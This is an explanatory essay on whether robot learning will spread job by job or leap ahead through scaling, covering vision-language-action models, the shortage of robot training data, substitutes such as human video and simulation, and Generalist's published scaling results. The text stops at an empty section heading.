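# Will robotics advance one application at a time or in sudden leaps from scaling?

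## The two predictions and how robots learn

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's control program on data instead of writing out its movements by hand. The field sped up after July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large neural network of the kind behind chatbots, which could also control a robot arm. Start-ups have since trained similar networks to fold laundry, pack parcels and assemble cardboard boxes, and investors have put billions of dollars into these companies.

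Roboticists disagree about how robots will spread to new jobs. On the application-by-application view, robots will become useful in one narrow job after another, because each job needs its own data, engineering and tests. On the scaling-leap view, larger models and datasets will make robots useful in many jobs within a short time. Both camps train neural networks on recorded examples and expect robots to do most physical work eventually. They disagree about how much of what a robot learns in one job carries over to the next, and looking at a single job shows why that is hard to settle.

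### How a robot learns to fold a box

Suppose two robot arms have to open a flattened cardboard box, fold the sides and tuck in the flaps. Most industrial arms would do this by motion replay, in which a technician saves a series of positions and the arm repeats the path through them. In *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (2026), the newsletter writer Packy McCormick and Evan Beard, head of the robot maker Standard Bots, liken replay to recording a macro in Excel. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts such "scripted motion" at the bottom of its scale of robot abilities and describes it as standard in car and electronics factories. It works very well for a weld that falls in the same spot on every car body. But if the cardboard lies two centimetres to the left, or a flap springs back, the arm follows the same path and misses the cardboard.

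A learned robot instead runs a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements, repeatedly in a short loop. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this loop worked in Google's RT-2. Engineers sent the network a camera image and asked what action the robot should take to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph stood on the counter. The network returned numbers specifying the gripper's target position, its angle, and how far to open or close it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle began again, dozens of times for one task. None of the robot recordings had included Taylor Swift, but the network could connect her name to the photograph because it had first trained on images and text from the web.

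Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are neural networks that take in images and a written instruction and output movements. Earlier systems used separate methods for perception, planning and control. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that if a person says "I'm thirsty," a VLA can work out the steps to fetch a drink, which an engineer would have had to hard-code until about three years ago.

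RT-2 would still have been bad at folding boxes. Its smallest version, with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), produced about five actions a second, and the arm moved jerkily. A robot needs closer to 50. The start-up Physical Intelligence, five of whose founders had worked on RT-2, reached that rate with its first model, π0, by having the network produce a whole stretch of movements at once. The technique, called flow matching, starts from random numbers and shifts them in a few passes towards a plausible motion. *π0* (2024) describes box assembly as one of the test tasks. Any fold or tuck can fail in an unexpected way, so the model has to correct its movements as it goes, and the arms have to brace the half-folded box against each other or the table. A rival company later timed π0 at roughly 34 seconds per box, which is about 1,700 commands at 50 a second.

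Those commands come from demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person does the job by controlling the arms remotely while a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements. Imitation learning then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded moment is close to what the person did. In its simplest form, training reduces the average of ‖*a\** − *â*‖², the squared distance between the person's movement *a\** and the network's movement *â*. Generalist, the start-up that timed π0, uses the same quantity in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* to track its models, measured on recordings it kept out of training. Even if this average is small, the robot can fail to fold a box, because a slightly wrong movement early on can leave the cardboard in a position that no demonstration covers, and the errors can then accumulate.

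Demonstrations are also slow to collect. Google's staff spent 17 months recording the roughly 130,000 demonstrations used to train RT-2, with 13 robots in three test kitchens, or about 590 per robot per month. Few tasks would justify that much work on their own, so developers now split training into two stages. Pretraining uses broad data from many tasks, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a small amount of data for the target task.

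Companies pretrain their models on different data. For π0, Physical Intelligence started with a network that others had already trained on web images and text, then added recordings from eight types of robot and public datasets. Generalist pretrained GEN-1, its April 2026 model, on half a million hours of everyday and industrial work, recorded by people wearing low-cost devices. The base model's training included no robot data, so a model like this is first trained on both the arms and the cardboard during fine-tuning.

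Generalist reports that a network of its older GEN-0 design succeeded 13% of the time when trained only on box folding, and 81% of the time when it was pretrained first. GEN-1 reached 99% with about one hour of robot data. The rise from 13% to 81% is cleaner evidence for the effect of pretraining, because nothing else differed. GEN-1 used more data and computation, but it also added reinforcement learning (in which a robot improves through its own attempts), human guidance and new ways of running the model, so nobody can credit the last 18 points to scale alone. Generalist also ran these tests itself, on tasks it picked. Still, few people in the field would dispute that broad pretraining makes the next task easier to teach, though they disagree about how far this goes.

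### Who predicts what

Beard, whose voice carries most of the essay with McCormick, gives the application-by-application view a mechanism. He grants that VLAs and related methods have widened what robots can do in controlled settings. What he denies is that any one breakthrough stands between the laboratory and the rest of the economy. In his account, progress consists of climbing "the gradient of variability", where variability is the range of tasks, surroundings and odd cases that a robot must cope with. He lists what varies:

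- the objects, from identical parts to thousands of different products
- the place, from a climate-controlled warehouse to a building site
- the complexity of the task
- the people nearby, from none (a caged robot) to co-workers in the same space
- the clarity of the instructions
- what the robot must do when something goes wrong: stop, or diagnose the fault and recover

Beard puts motion replay at the bottom of the gradient and a McDonald's worker who changes station every three minutes at the top. Almost all economically valuable work lies in between. Beard expects robots to take over this work in small steps, the way makers of self-driving cars widen the operating domain, the stated conditions in which their system is meant to work.

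His remark that these variables multiply is important. If each of the six had just five settings, there would be 15,625 combinations, and a company that had to gather data and run tests for every one would have to go job by job. If a model could learn each setting separately and then combine them freely, it would need to learn only thirty settings. These figures are only illustrative, and real variables are harder to separate. But people who expect sudden leaps from scaling are in effect betting that the number of cases robots must be trained on will be much closer to thirty than to 15,625.

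Generalist states that bet most boldly. In August 2026 it announced a model that attempts a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, and succeeds 59% of the time on average over ten short tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* concludes from this result and the trend leading up to it that "past a certain threshold of pretraining, the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". A robot would then become useful in "seconds, not months", and anyone able to show it a task could put it to work.

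Physical Intelligence had set out the reasoning behind such hopes in 2024. No collection of robot data compares with the text on the web, so a robot that learns a skill from scratch needs a large dataset collected with that robot for that application. A single model trained across many robots and skills would need only a little data from each. The company cited language software as a precedent, since general models had overtaken specialised programs at the tasks those programs were built for. Its stated aim is a model that will "control any robot to do any task", and it expects such models to bring on a "Cambrian explosion" of applications by lowering the cost of building them. Today anyone with an idea for a language app can rent an existing model, while a roboticist has to build nearly everything first. Physical Intelligence (2026) plans to close that gap with models that others can reuse.

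Its own examples are more complicated than the slogan suggests. The start-up Weave, which folds laundry with Physical Intelligence's models, still fine-tunes them for the job, and its staff step in remotely when a fold goes wrong. Adding Weave's recordings to the pretraining data halved these interventions per load. Believers in scaling can take this as evidence that a general model improves with more data, but Beard could argue that the robot improved because the added data came from laundry.

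Beard describes his opponents as waiting for a threshold beyond which robots "can walk into any room and do whatever they're told". Generalist's claims about GEN-1 were more graded than that. The company expected each new generation of model to master a further set of more complex tasks, much as GPT-3 became good enough for advertising copy where GPT-2 had not been. That is a staircase, and the argument is then about how high and how wide the steps are. (In another variant, the leap comes from outside robotics: according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, thinks a future general-purpose language model might do it.)

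Skild AI, which builds control software for other companies' robots, takes a position between the two predictions. Its co-founder Abhinav Gupta accepts the comparison with ChatGPT but expects the moment to arrive one deployment at a time, according to a summary of his case in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026). Deepak Pathak, the chief executive, told NVIDIA that learning by experience "is the step change that has happened in robotics". The company rejects the idea that researchers can perfect a model first and deploy it afterwards. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* describes a robot in the company's own kitchen that cooked an egg successfully after one week of work. The team spent another two months getting it to do so dependably when the eggs or the kitchen set-up changed.

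Skild proposes a cycle. Engineers adapt a general model to several jobs, each of the resulting specialists gathers data at work, and that data is used to train the general model further, so the next job should start from a better model. The thousandth recording of a robot opening the same bottle cap adds little for that robot, but it may still help a general model that is learning many tasks. If this works, deploying robots one application at a time would produce the leap, or at least a steady acceleration. If data from one job doesn't help much with others, the process would amount to ordinary contract engineering built around a larger model.

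Everyone quoted here has a financial interest in the answer. Beard sells robots and training tools to factories and logistics firms today, and customers who expect a universal robot next year have a reason to delay buying. Generalist raised $400 million in June 2026 at a $2 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (2026), and Generalist's *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI* links the funding to the prospect of billions more robots. Karol Hausman, head of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that the founders looked for investors who would not press for early revenue, and investors that patient need the prospect of a very large return. Skild, valued at over $14 billion, announced its deployment philosophy in the same post as an annual revenue run rate of $100 million. Jeff Bezos has invested in Generalist, Physical Intelligence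 and Skild. None of this makes the arguments wrong, but nearly all the performance figures come from the companies themselves.

### Capability, cost and numbers

People who argue about a "leap" in robotics often have different quantities in mind. One is capability, meaning which tasks a robot can do, in what conditions and how often it succeeds. Another is the work needed to add another task, including demonstrations, engineering and validation (gathering enough test evidence to trust the robot with the job). The third is the number of robots in regular use. Capability can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the other two.

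With language models, these came years apart. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and for the first time one model could translate, answer trivia questions and do many other tasks without separate training for each. This mainly reduced the work needed to add a task, since a user could now describe it or give a few examples instead of training a new system. The quality was middling. By Generalist's summary, GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% accuracy across a broad set of language tasks when given one example, and up to about 65% with many more. Most people had never heard of it. The number of users jumped two years later with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million a month within two months of its launch. Agents that could carry out long pieces of work by themselves, such as Claude Code, did not arrive until 2025. Understanding AI, which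 describes these stages, adds that the potential was already clear in 2020 to those who knew where to look.

A scaling leap did happen in language, but it took five years. For robots, that sequence suggests an order of events at best, because nobody agrees on where robotics stands in it. Understanding AI dates the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics to RT-2 in July 2023. Hausman himself has called RT-2's performance with the Coke can both a moment of "huge excitement" and "pretty pathetic". Generalist compares its own models of April and August 2026 to GPT-3. ChatGPT came two years after GPT-3, and the same gap would put mass use of robots in 2025 by the first dating, which did not happen, or in 2028 by Generalist's. Because these dates differ by three years, the analogy is hard to refute and lends little support to any particular date.

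Adoption, the last stage, also differs for physical reasons. ChatGPT spread fast because its users already owned the computers and phones they needed. The columnist Sarah O'Connor, in *When robots meet commercial reality*, doubts that robots will spread that way soon. In the Spanish version of the column, Gestión's *"Momento ChatGPT" para robótica no está a la vuelta de la esquina*, she argues that a company can adopt generative AI with a monthly subscription, while robot systems take planning, time and money. Some warehouse projects spend three years in planning. Her main example is the American supermarket chain Kroger, which said in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses while expanding its work with delivery firms that use freelance shoppers. The business case had failed even though the robots were no less capable than before.

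There are similar gaps between the other quantities. Skild's egg robot could be filmed succeeding after about a tenth of the time the whole job took, and the rest of the time went into the effort of finishing the job. Low speed can also keep a capable robot out of use. Skild's engineers note that a robot that is 99.9% accurate but ten times too slow is useless on a line where every station must finish in roughly the same time. And the number of robots in use can grow without any learning, since most industrial robots now at work run on motion replay.

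Whether robotics has had a breakthrough depends heavily on how it is measured. Wang would count the problem as mature once robots can complete 80% of assigned tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, given only spoken or written commands. That would be a huge jump in capability, but a packing line that failed on one order in five would still need a person beside it.

### What each prediction implies

The three positions differ on these measures as follows. Some entries are inferences, because the companies are far more specific about capability and cost than about how many robots will be at work and when.

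| | Application by application | Skild's middle position | Scaling leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Grows along the gradient of variability; success in the laboratory carries over poorly to messier settings | Broad early on, but reliable only after work in the field | Rises sharply with new model generations, including on tasks and in places absent from the training data |
| **Cost of one more task** | Falls slowly, because data, engineering and validation recur with each job | Falls with each deployment that feeds data back to the general model | Falls to almost nothing past some amount of pretraining |
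| **Number in use** | Climbs steadily, one kind of job after another | Climbs with deployments, faster as each gets cheaper | Climbs in many kinds of work at about the same time, once the cost has fallen |

Another impressive demonstration is weak evidence for choosing between the two predictions, because Beard already concedes that laboratory robots do remarkable things. A video is even weaker evidence, since a clip of a success looks the same whether the robot succeeds 10% or 99% of the time. To count against Beard's position, a result would have to show one model working reliably across widely different jobs and surroundings that its makers did not train it for, preferably in tests run by someone else.

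The number of robots in use can be misleading. Capability could leap while the number grows slowly, if factories and warehouses need years to plan and install equipment. The number could also grow quickly because companies install thousands of copies of one well-engineered machine, which would be little evidence about scaling. If many different jobs became possible at about the same time with the same underlying model, that would favour the view that scaling brings sudden leaps.

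The clearest remaining difference between the positions is how much time and money they expect one more task to take at a given level of reliability. Generalist's 59% success after a few seconds of demonstration and 99% after an hour of robot data represent very different levels of reliability, and neither result includes the weeks a customer may spend on installation and testing. The application-by-application view would be seriously weakened if the total time and money, including validation, fell to a small fraction of today's level across dissimilar jobs. The scaling-leap view would be weakened if each new customer still took months after several more generations of larger models. Skild reports more than 60 paying customers within ten months of its first commercial deployment, which is consistent with either view without published data on how long the sixtieth customer took compared with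 the first.

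## The argument from scarce robot data, and the replies

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. Nobody has left behind a similar record of robot movements, so somebody has to pay for one. Sceptics of a sudden leap build on this difference, and their argument has four premises:

- Companies could make language models broadly capable because the internet gave them an enormous store of text.
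- No comparable store of robot data exists.
- Simulation, human video and web text cannot stand in for it when a robot has to handle objects.
- Data for one skill does little for the next, so developers must pay for each skill separately.

The conclusion is that robots will take up jobs one by one, as fast as companies can afford to collect the data. Much of this depends on the last premise. If only the other three hold, general-purpose robots will come late, but they could still arrive all at once when the data exists.

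In May 2025 roboticists at a conference in Atlanta debated the motion "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) summarised both sides in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, published in *Science Robotics*. An accompanying editorial quantified the shortage of robot data.

### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at UC Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or look at all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robot data has to pair video with the motor commands behind each movement, and one way to collect it is teleoperation. The largest reported teleoperation dataset held about one year of data, which many people and robots together had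 recorded in just under a year. At that pace, a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect.

Goldberg doesn't list his conversion rates, but the order of magnitude is easy to reproduce. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) and a token averages three-quarters of a word, the training text contains about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 86,000 years to read it. At eight hours a day, it would take over 250,000 years, so the exact figure is not reliable.

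The weakest step is the last one, from one year of data to a wait of 100,000 years, because it assumes the pace of collection stays fixed. Generalist's half a million hours equal about 57 years of continuous experience. If those hours count, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. Closing the rest would take around eleven doublings, or eleven years if the dataset doubles annually and under six if it doubles every six months. But each doubling requires as much new data as has already been collected, so the last few would be very expensive. The hours also may not count under Goldberg's definition, since they come from people wearing recording devices and contain no robot motor commands.

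It is also uncertain how much data robots need. Language-model companies used 100,000 years of data because it was available, and nobody has shown that a robot needs as much. An eighteen-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, or twelve years, and can learn most manual jobs. Generalist already has nearly five times that many hours of data. But people get a head start from evolution, and language models write well only after training on far more text than any person reads. The requirement could be almost anywhere between twelve and 100,000 years of data.

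An hour of reading is also probably not equivalent to an hour of handling things. A person reads about 20,000 tokens in an hour. In the same time, a two-armed robot that receives 50 commands a second, each with fourteen numbers for its joints and grippers, generates about 2.5 million numbers, not counting camera images. But most of those numbers are easy to predict from the ones just before them. The robot may also spend the hour folding one towel sixty times, while 20,000 tokens of text could cover subjects as different as law, cooking and military history.

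Data from Goldberg's own company, Ambi, shows how much variety matters. Over four years, Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is over a third of Generalist's total, but it averages about seven seconds per parcel, and the movement is much the same each time. The data is valuable for sorting parcels, but nobody would expect a robot to learn to button a shirt from it. The gap in hours is therefore only a rough guide to how much useful data is missing.

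### What a robot can learn from the web

Some of those 100,000 years help robots as well, as RT-2 showed when it connected Taylor Swift's name to her photograph. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a sign warning of a slippery floor. A language model can reasonably guess what happens to someone who walks across the floor, so a robot with that knowledge doesn't have to learn it by falling. Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that five years earlier, researchers had basically no idea how to give machines this kind of common sense.

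So robot data only has to supply what the web lacks, which is mostly physical data. Generalist credits vision-language pretraining with "semantic generalization", roughly the ability to handle unfamiliar names and objects, but says robotics still lacked a way to scale up training on its own physical data.

Moravec's paradox helps explain why the line falls there. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, which people now do without conscious thought, while abstract reasoning is recent and takes effort. People can't write down what they don't know they are doing, so almost nobody writing a recipe mentions how hard to squeeze an egg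 when cracking it.

Moravec's paradox describes which problems had proved hard for machines, and it doesn't imply that those problems will stay hard. Walking is an evolutionarily old skill, yet engineers now train robots to walk in simulation.

Speed is an obstacle to using more of this knowledge, as it was for RT-2. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues point out in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that the most powerful vision-language models have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. These models also produce discrete tokens, whereas a robot arm needs continuous control.

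### Whether each skill needs its own data

Everyday Robots, a project at X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company, used a vast amount of simulated practice to teach robots a single skill. According to X's *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project*, tens of thousands of virtual robots practised sorting office waste in a simulator each night. The team then continued the training on real robots and fed the results back into the simulated data. Hans Peter Brondmo, who led the project, and his co-author Hurst report 240 million simulated robot runs in 2022, most of them for one trash-sorting model. They expect every skill to need a similar number.

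The application-by-application view needs every skill to require data on this scale, but the figure of 240 million runs mainly reflects what one method required. Everyday Robots relied partly on reinforcement learning, which can take a huge number of attempts when the robot starts with little idea of the task. After pretraining, Generalist's GEN-1 learned to fold boxes from about an hour of robot data. Everyday Robots' task, sorting rubbish in working offices, is arguably harder, but the gap between the two amounts is so large that the premise looks wrong as a general rule.

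Levine accepts part of the sceptics' argument, telling the podcast TWIML AI that "each robotic application is just an enormous amount of work." His company plans to build general models, betting that skills share structure. For example, opening a drawer and opening an oven both involve finding a handle, gripping it and pulling in the direction the mechanism allows, so a robot that can do one shouldn't have to learn the other from scratch.

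If *N* skills each need *c* hours of data from scratch, the total is *N* × *c*. If broad pretraining takes *P* hours of data once, and each skill then needs a smaller amount *a*, the total is *P* + *N* × *a*. Pretraining requires less data overall once *N* is larger than *P* / (*c* − *a*). With Generalist's 500,000 hours for *P*, one hour for *a*, and a guess of 1,000 hours for *c*, that threshold is about 500 skills. It falls to about 50 if learning each skill from scratch takes 10,000 hours. The two camps disagree about whether *a* will fall close to zero for nearly every skill or only for those that resemble the pretraining data.

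There is decent evidence that *a* is smaller than *c*. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute reports that models pretrained on many tasks learned new ones with a fraction of the data that single-task models needed. A more important factor is how quickly *a* rises as the new task becomes less like the old ones.

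Goldberg gives modest examples of transfer between what he calls "adjacent" skills: Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, and the robotaxi company Waymo added highway merging. Generalist hopes for much broader transfer. It has recorded data with about 9,000 variations of hand and tool, reasoning that "hands can change, physics does not". The count includes printed parts and modified versions of its standard two-finger gripper, so the real variety may be smaller than it appears.

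### Cheaper substitutes for robot data

The total cost of robot data also depends on the price of collecting each hour of it. At Physical Intelligence, teleoperation runs around the clock. Operators move "leader" arms attached to their own arms, software transfers the motions to the robot, and the team annotates and filters the recordings. Jost Tobias Springenberg, a researcher at the company, estimates that getting the data right accounts for more than half of the work, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2025).

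Academic researchers have brought down the price of equipment. The essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits two projects, ALOHA (a kit of inexpensive teleoperated arms) and UMI (a handheld gripper with a camera), with showing that good demonstrations don't require a $30,000 arm. Generalist collects data without a robot, according to the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. People wear its "data hands", pincers that capture small movements and images, while they do manual work. Understanding AI found that some start-ups, such as Shift, simply film people, while others put workers in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move as a robot would.

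Joel Jang, a researcher at Nvidia, argues in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026) that every major breakthrough in AI came from data that people had already produced in bulk, and that robotics will also have to draw on human experience to get enough data.

Goldberg was discouraged by the same source. By his count YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, at least a third of what a vision-language model trains on. But software can only roughly track hands and objects in flat images, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. He sees a similar lack of precision in simulation. When a gripper touches an object, the outcome depends on friction, tiny deformations and exactly where the edges meet, all of which are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

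Others are more hopeful about simulation. In *CyberDemo*, Wang (2024) questioned the belief that demonstrations on the real robot are always best, and proposed training a multi-fingered hand on human demonstrations collected in a simulator.

Levine's objection would hold even if the measurements were perfect. His essay *Sporks of AGI* treats simulation, human video and handheld grippers as surrogates for robot experience. Engineers who use them have to decide how they correspond to the robot, for instance that a person's wrist in a video stands for the robot's wrist. A more powerful network is better at telling the surrogate from the real thing, so its behaviour in one case is less likely to carry over to the other. Engineers could hide the differences, say by masking out the human hand, but this would also hide information that a strong model could use. Levine would therefore use surrogate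 data to supplement robot data, not to replace it.

If Levine is right, substitutes for robot data should lose some of their value as models improve, which is a problem for anyone hoping to scale up on cheap data. Generalist's results are evidence against the strong form of this worry. Generalist pretrained GEN-0 without robot data as well, so the gain in box folding from pretraining came from recordings of people using its devices. Those devices use pincers, though, which resemble a robot's gripper much more closely than filmed bare hands do. The models also still needed some robot data at the end, as Levine would expect. Each side has a commercial interest in its position, since Physical Intelligence has invested heavily in teleoperation and Generalist in wearables.

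Readers of Levine's essay raised some of the best objections. In response to his tennis analogy, one reader pointed out that players develop most of their skill in drills, which are a surrogate for real matches. On that view, the useful question is how much real robot data a robot needs. Another reader argued that the answer depends on the robot, since human recordings may match a dexterous hand more closely than data from a robot with a simple gripper would.

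### What a camera misses

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks that many humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. They were inspired by the success of neural networks in speech recognition, image labelling and language. But in each case, Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), engineers first prepared the signal in ways specific to the problem. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineers' work on how much of a voice a distant listener needs to understand it. Writing and photography also preserve what a later reader or viewer needs. No such technology exists for touch, which people cannot properly record, transmit or replay.

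Human hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also cites two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long.

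She does light the match, however. She could see what she was doing, could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and had presumably learned to strike matches with working fingertips. The films don't establish what a robot could learn from vision alone, but they suggest that losing the sense of touch makes the task much slower and leads to many more failed attempts, both of which matter on a production line.

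The problem largely doesn't affect some jobs. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force at the wrist, a hand that only opens and closes, and a precision of one to three centimetres. Brooks's argument is also specifically about humanoids that can do any manual task a person can, which Figure and Tesla intend to train on video. Robots with simple grippers could be useful in many jobs without that dexterity. If he is right, a leap would reach fewer jobs, especially in fine assembly, but could still happen in coarser work.

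Engineers can record some of what video leaves out. At the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, people demonstrate tasks such as engine assembly with handheld grippers that move the same way as the robot's own and have the same sensors, including force sensors. Brooks himself singles out a device from MIT in which a robot hand, mounted about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand, copies its movements. The robot hand has touch sensors on its fingers and palm, and the wearer feels some of the force through the joints. The main attraction of online video is that it already exists, whereas both of these methods need people to record new data with special equipment.

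### Robots that collect data as they work

Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually come from data and learning. For the next few years, he advises putting robots into paid work early and saving the data they record. Industry has thousands of robots running day and night, but companies keep little of the data, and a robot that repeats one weld all day produces little useful data anyway. He prefers jobs such as parcel sorting, where the objects vary but the task and surroundings barely do. To make a robot reliable enough for customers, he would combine learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering", his term for methods based on geometry and physics that engineers can test part by part. Ambi's machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and human operators help out. Ambi sells this kind of machine, so Goldberg has an interest in the advice.

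Levine arrives at a similar plan, although he is far more optimistic about general models. He told Patel that he thinks about when this cycle of work and learning will start, and that a company can start sooner if it defines the robot's first job more narrowly. He thinks many manipulation tasks suit learning on the job better than driving does. A robot can refold a botched T-shirt and learn from the mistake, whereas a driving error can have serious consequences before anyone corrects it. People nearby can also teach the robot with little effort. While working on π0.5, a later model than π0, Physical Intelligence's staff found that once the robot was competent enough to follow instructions, they could improve it just by talking it through a chore step by step.

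For now this is more a plan than a common practice. Levine writes in the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, that most robot learning systems are still trained mainly on demonstrations. Weave's laundry robots are an early exception, although their recordings were used to help with the same job.

A large fleet could close the gap quickly. Ten thousand robots running nonstop would record 100,000 years of experience in a decade. But the data would be diverse only if the robots worked in many different jobs, which is what the data was supposed to make possible. The solution, as in Skild's cycle, is to start with a few narrow jobs and expand from there. Whether the pace then picks up depends on how much each job's data helps with the next.

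### Which premises experiments can settle

Researchers can test that last question directly by teaching a robot new tasks with and without pretraining, and measuring how many hours of data it needs to reach a fixed success rate. Using tasks that are less and less like the pretraining data would also show how fast the advantage of pretraining fades.

Levine's doubt about substitutes also implies that recordings of people should help less as networks grow. Researchers could test this by training larger and larger networks with and without them, while holding the amount of robot data fixed. If Generalist is right, the benefit of the recordings should last or grow. To test Brooks's argument, researchers could train the same robot on the same task with its touch sensors on and off, using a task more like striking a match than folding a towel. A robot that did equally well without touch would count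 against him, although sensors much cruder than a fingertip might fail to help even if touch is essential.

How long robots will lack an internet-sized store of data depends on how much companies are willing to spend, so no single experiment can determine it. Nobody can yet calculate how many years of data a general-purpose robot would need, either. The closest available evidence is how quickly a model's errors fall as its dataset grows.

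## Scaling experiments: how error falls with more data and larger models

Developers of language models can estimate how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. They train a series of smaller models on increasing amounts of data, fit a curve to the errors, and extend the curve. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. If robot learning has dependable scaling laws, a company can estimate how much its models would improve with ten times as much data, and scaling becomes much easier to finance.

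A 2024 meta-analysis of robotics papers by Sartor and Thompson found that performance improves with data, model size and computation, roughly along the kind of curve seen in language models. But the papers used different robots and tasks, so the overall trend is a poor guide to what one developer would gain by doubling its data. Measuring that gain requires training the same model repeatedly while changing one thing. A study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 did this with the variety of environments and objects. According to the summary in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), robots handled new settings better as the number of environments and objects grew, approximately following a power law, while additional demonstrations soon stopped helping. Companies with far larger datasets have since published their own experiments.

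### How much data halves the error

The simplest scaling law for data, and the one that Generalist fits to its models, is a power law:

L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

- D is the size of the pretraining dataset. Generalist counts it in action trajectories, which are recorded stretches of movement.
- L(D) is the error in predicting movements on recordings kept out of training, after fine-tuning on a fixed amount of task data.
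- Dc is a constant that comes out of the fit. It equals the dataset size at which the formula gives an error of exactly 1, and it shifts the whole curve up or down.
- α, the exponent, sets how steeply the error falls.

Multiplying the data by k divides the error by k^α, whatever the value of Dc. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. Generalist doesn't state its exponent, so the exponents below are illustrative. The last column starts from the 270,000 hours that Generalist had in November 2025 and assumes that it keeps adding 10,000 hours a week, its pace at the time.

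| Exponent α (illustrative) | Error removed by one doubling of data | Data needed to halve the error | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times as much | about 530 years |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 times as much | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as much | 1.6 years |

All three cases are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, which is how companies usually present them. Readers also need to know the slope, because it determines whether halving the error would take two years or be infeasible. Generalist has since sped up its data collection and had half a million hours by April 2026, so the times in the last column are too long, but no plausible acceleration would make halving the error feasible in the first row.

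The formula also implies that the error can fall towards zero, which cannot happen in practice. For example, some people fold the left flap of a box first and others the right, and no network can always predict which. Many scaling laws therefore add a constant for the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The curve flattens as the error approaches this constant, which can be hard to estimate from the early part of the curve.

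### What Generalist measured

Generalist published its scaling law with the model GEN-0 in a post on the company's blog. The post was not peer reviewed, and only Generalist holds the data. The data covers 270,000 hours of manipulation, which people recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces.

Generalist compared models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters on how well they predicted the next movement in a long task left out of pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, while the larger two kept improving with more training. Generalist calls this stall "ossification", a term from language-model research, where it was seen in networks about a hundred times smaller. The company also describes the difference as a "phase transition", but it compared no models between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

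To vary the data, Generalist pretrained copies of the model on different portions of its dataset, then fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining lowered the prediction error on all 16. The fine-tuning data came from different people and entirely different places than the pretraining data, so recordings shared between the two datasets can't explain the result. For one set of tasks, which involved sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging clothes, Generalist used the fitted curve to forecast the error after a billion trajectories. It uses such forecasts in talks with partners about how much data a job will need.

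Generalist then tested whether the gains carried over to real robots, in blind comparisons of the models. When it fine-tuned on only 5.6 hours of task data, the models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Using about a hundred times more task data still improved the results, and the best models combined all of the pretraining data with all of Generalist's task data, which totaled over 550 hours. The company quotes a 99% success rate, but this is a peak in certain cases, not an average. At this stage, before GEN-1's results with an hour of robot data, pretraining reduced the need for task data but did not come close to eliminating it.

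### Success rates at different dataset sizes

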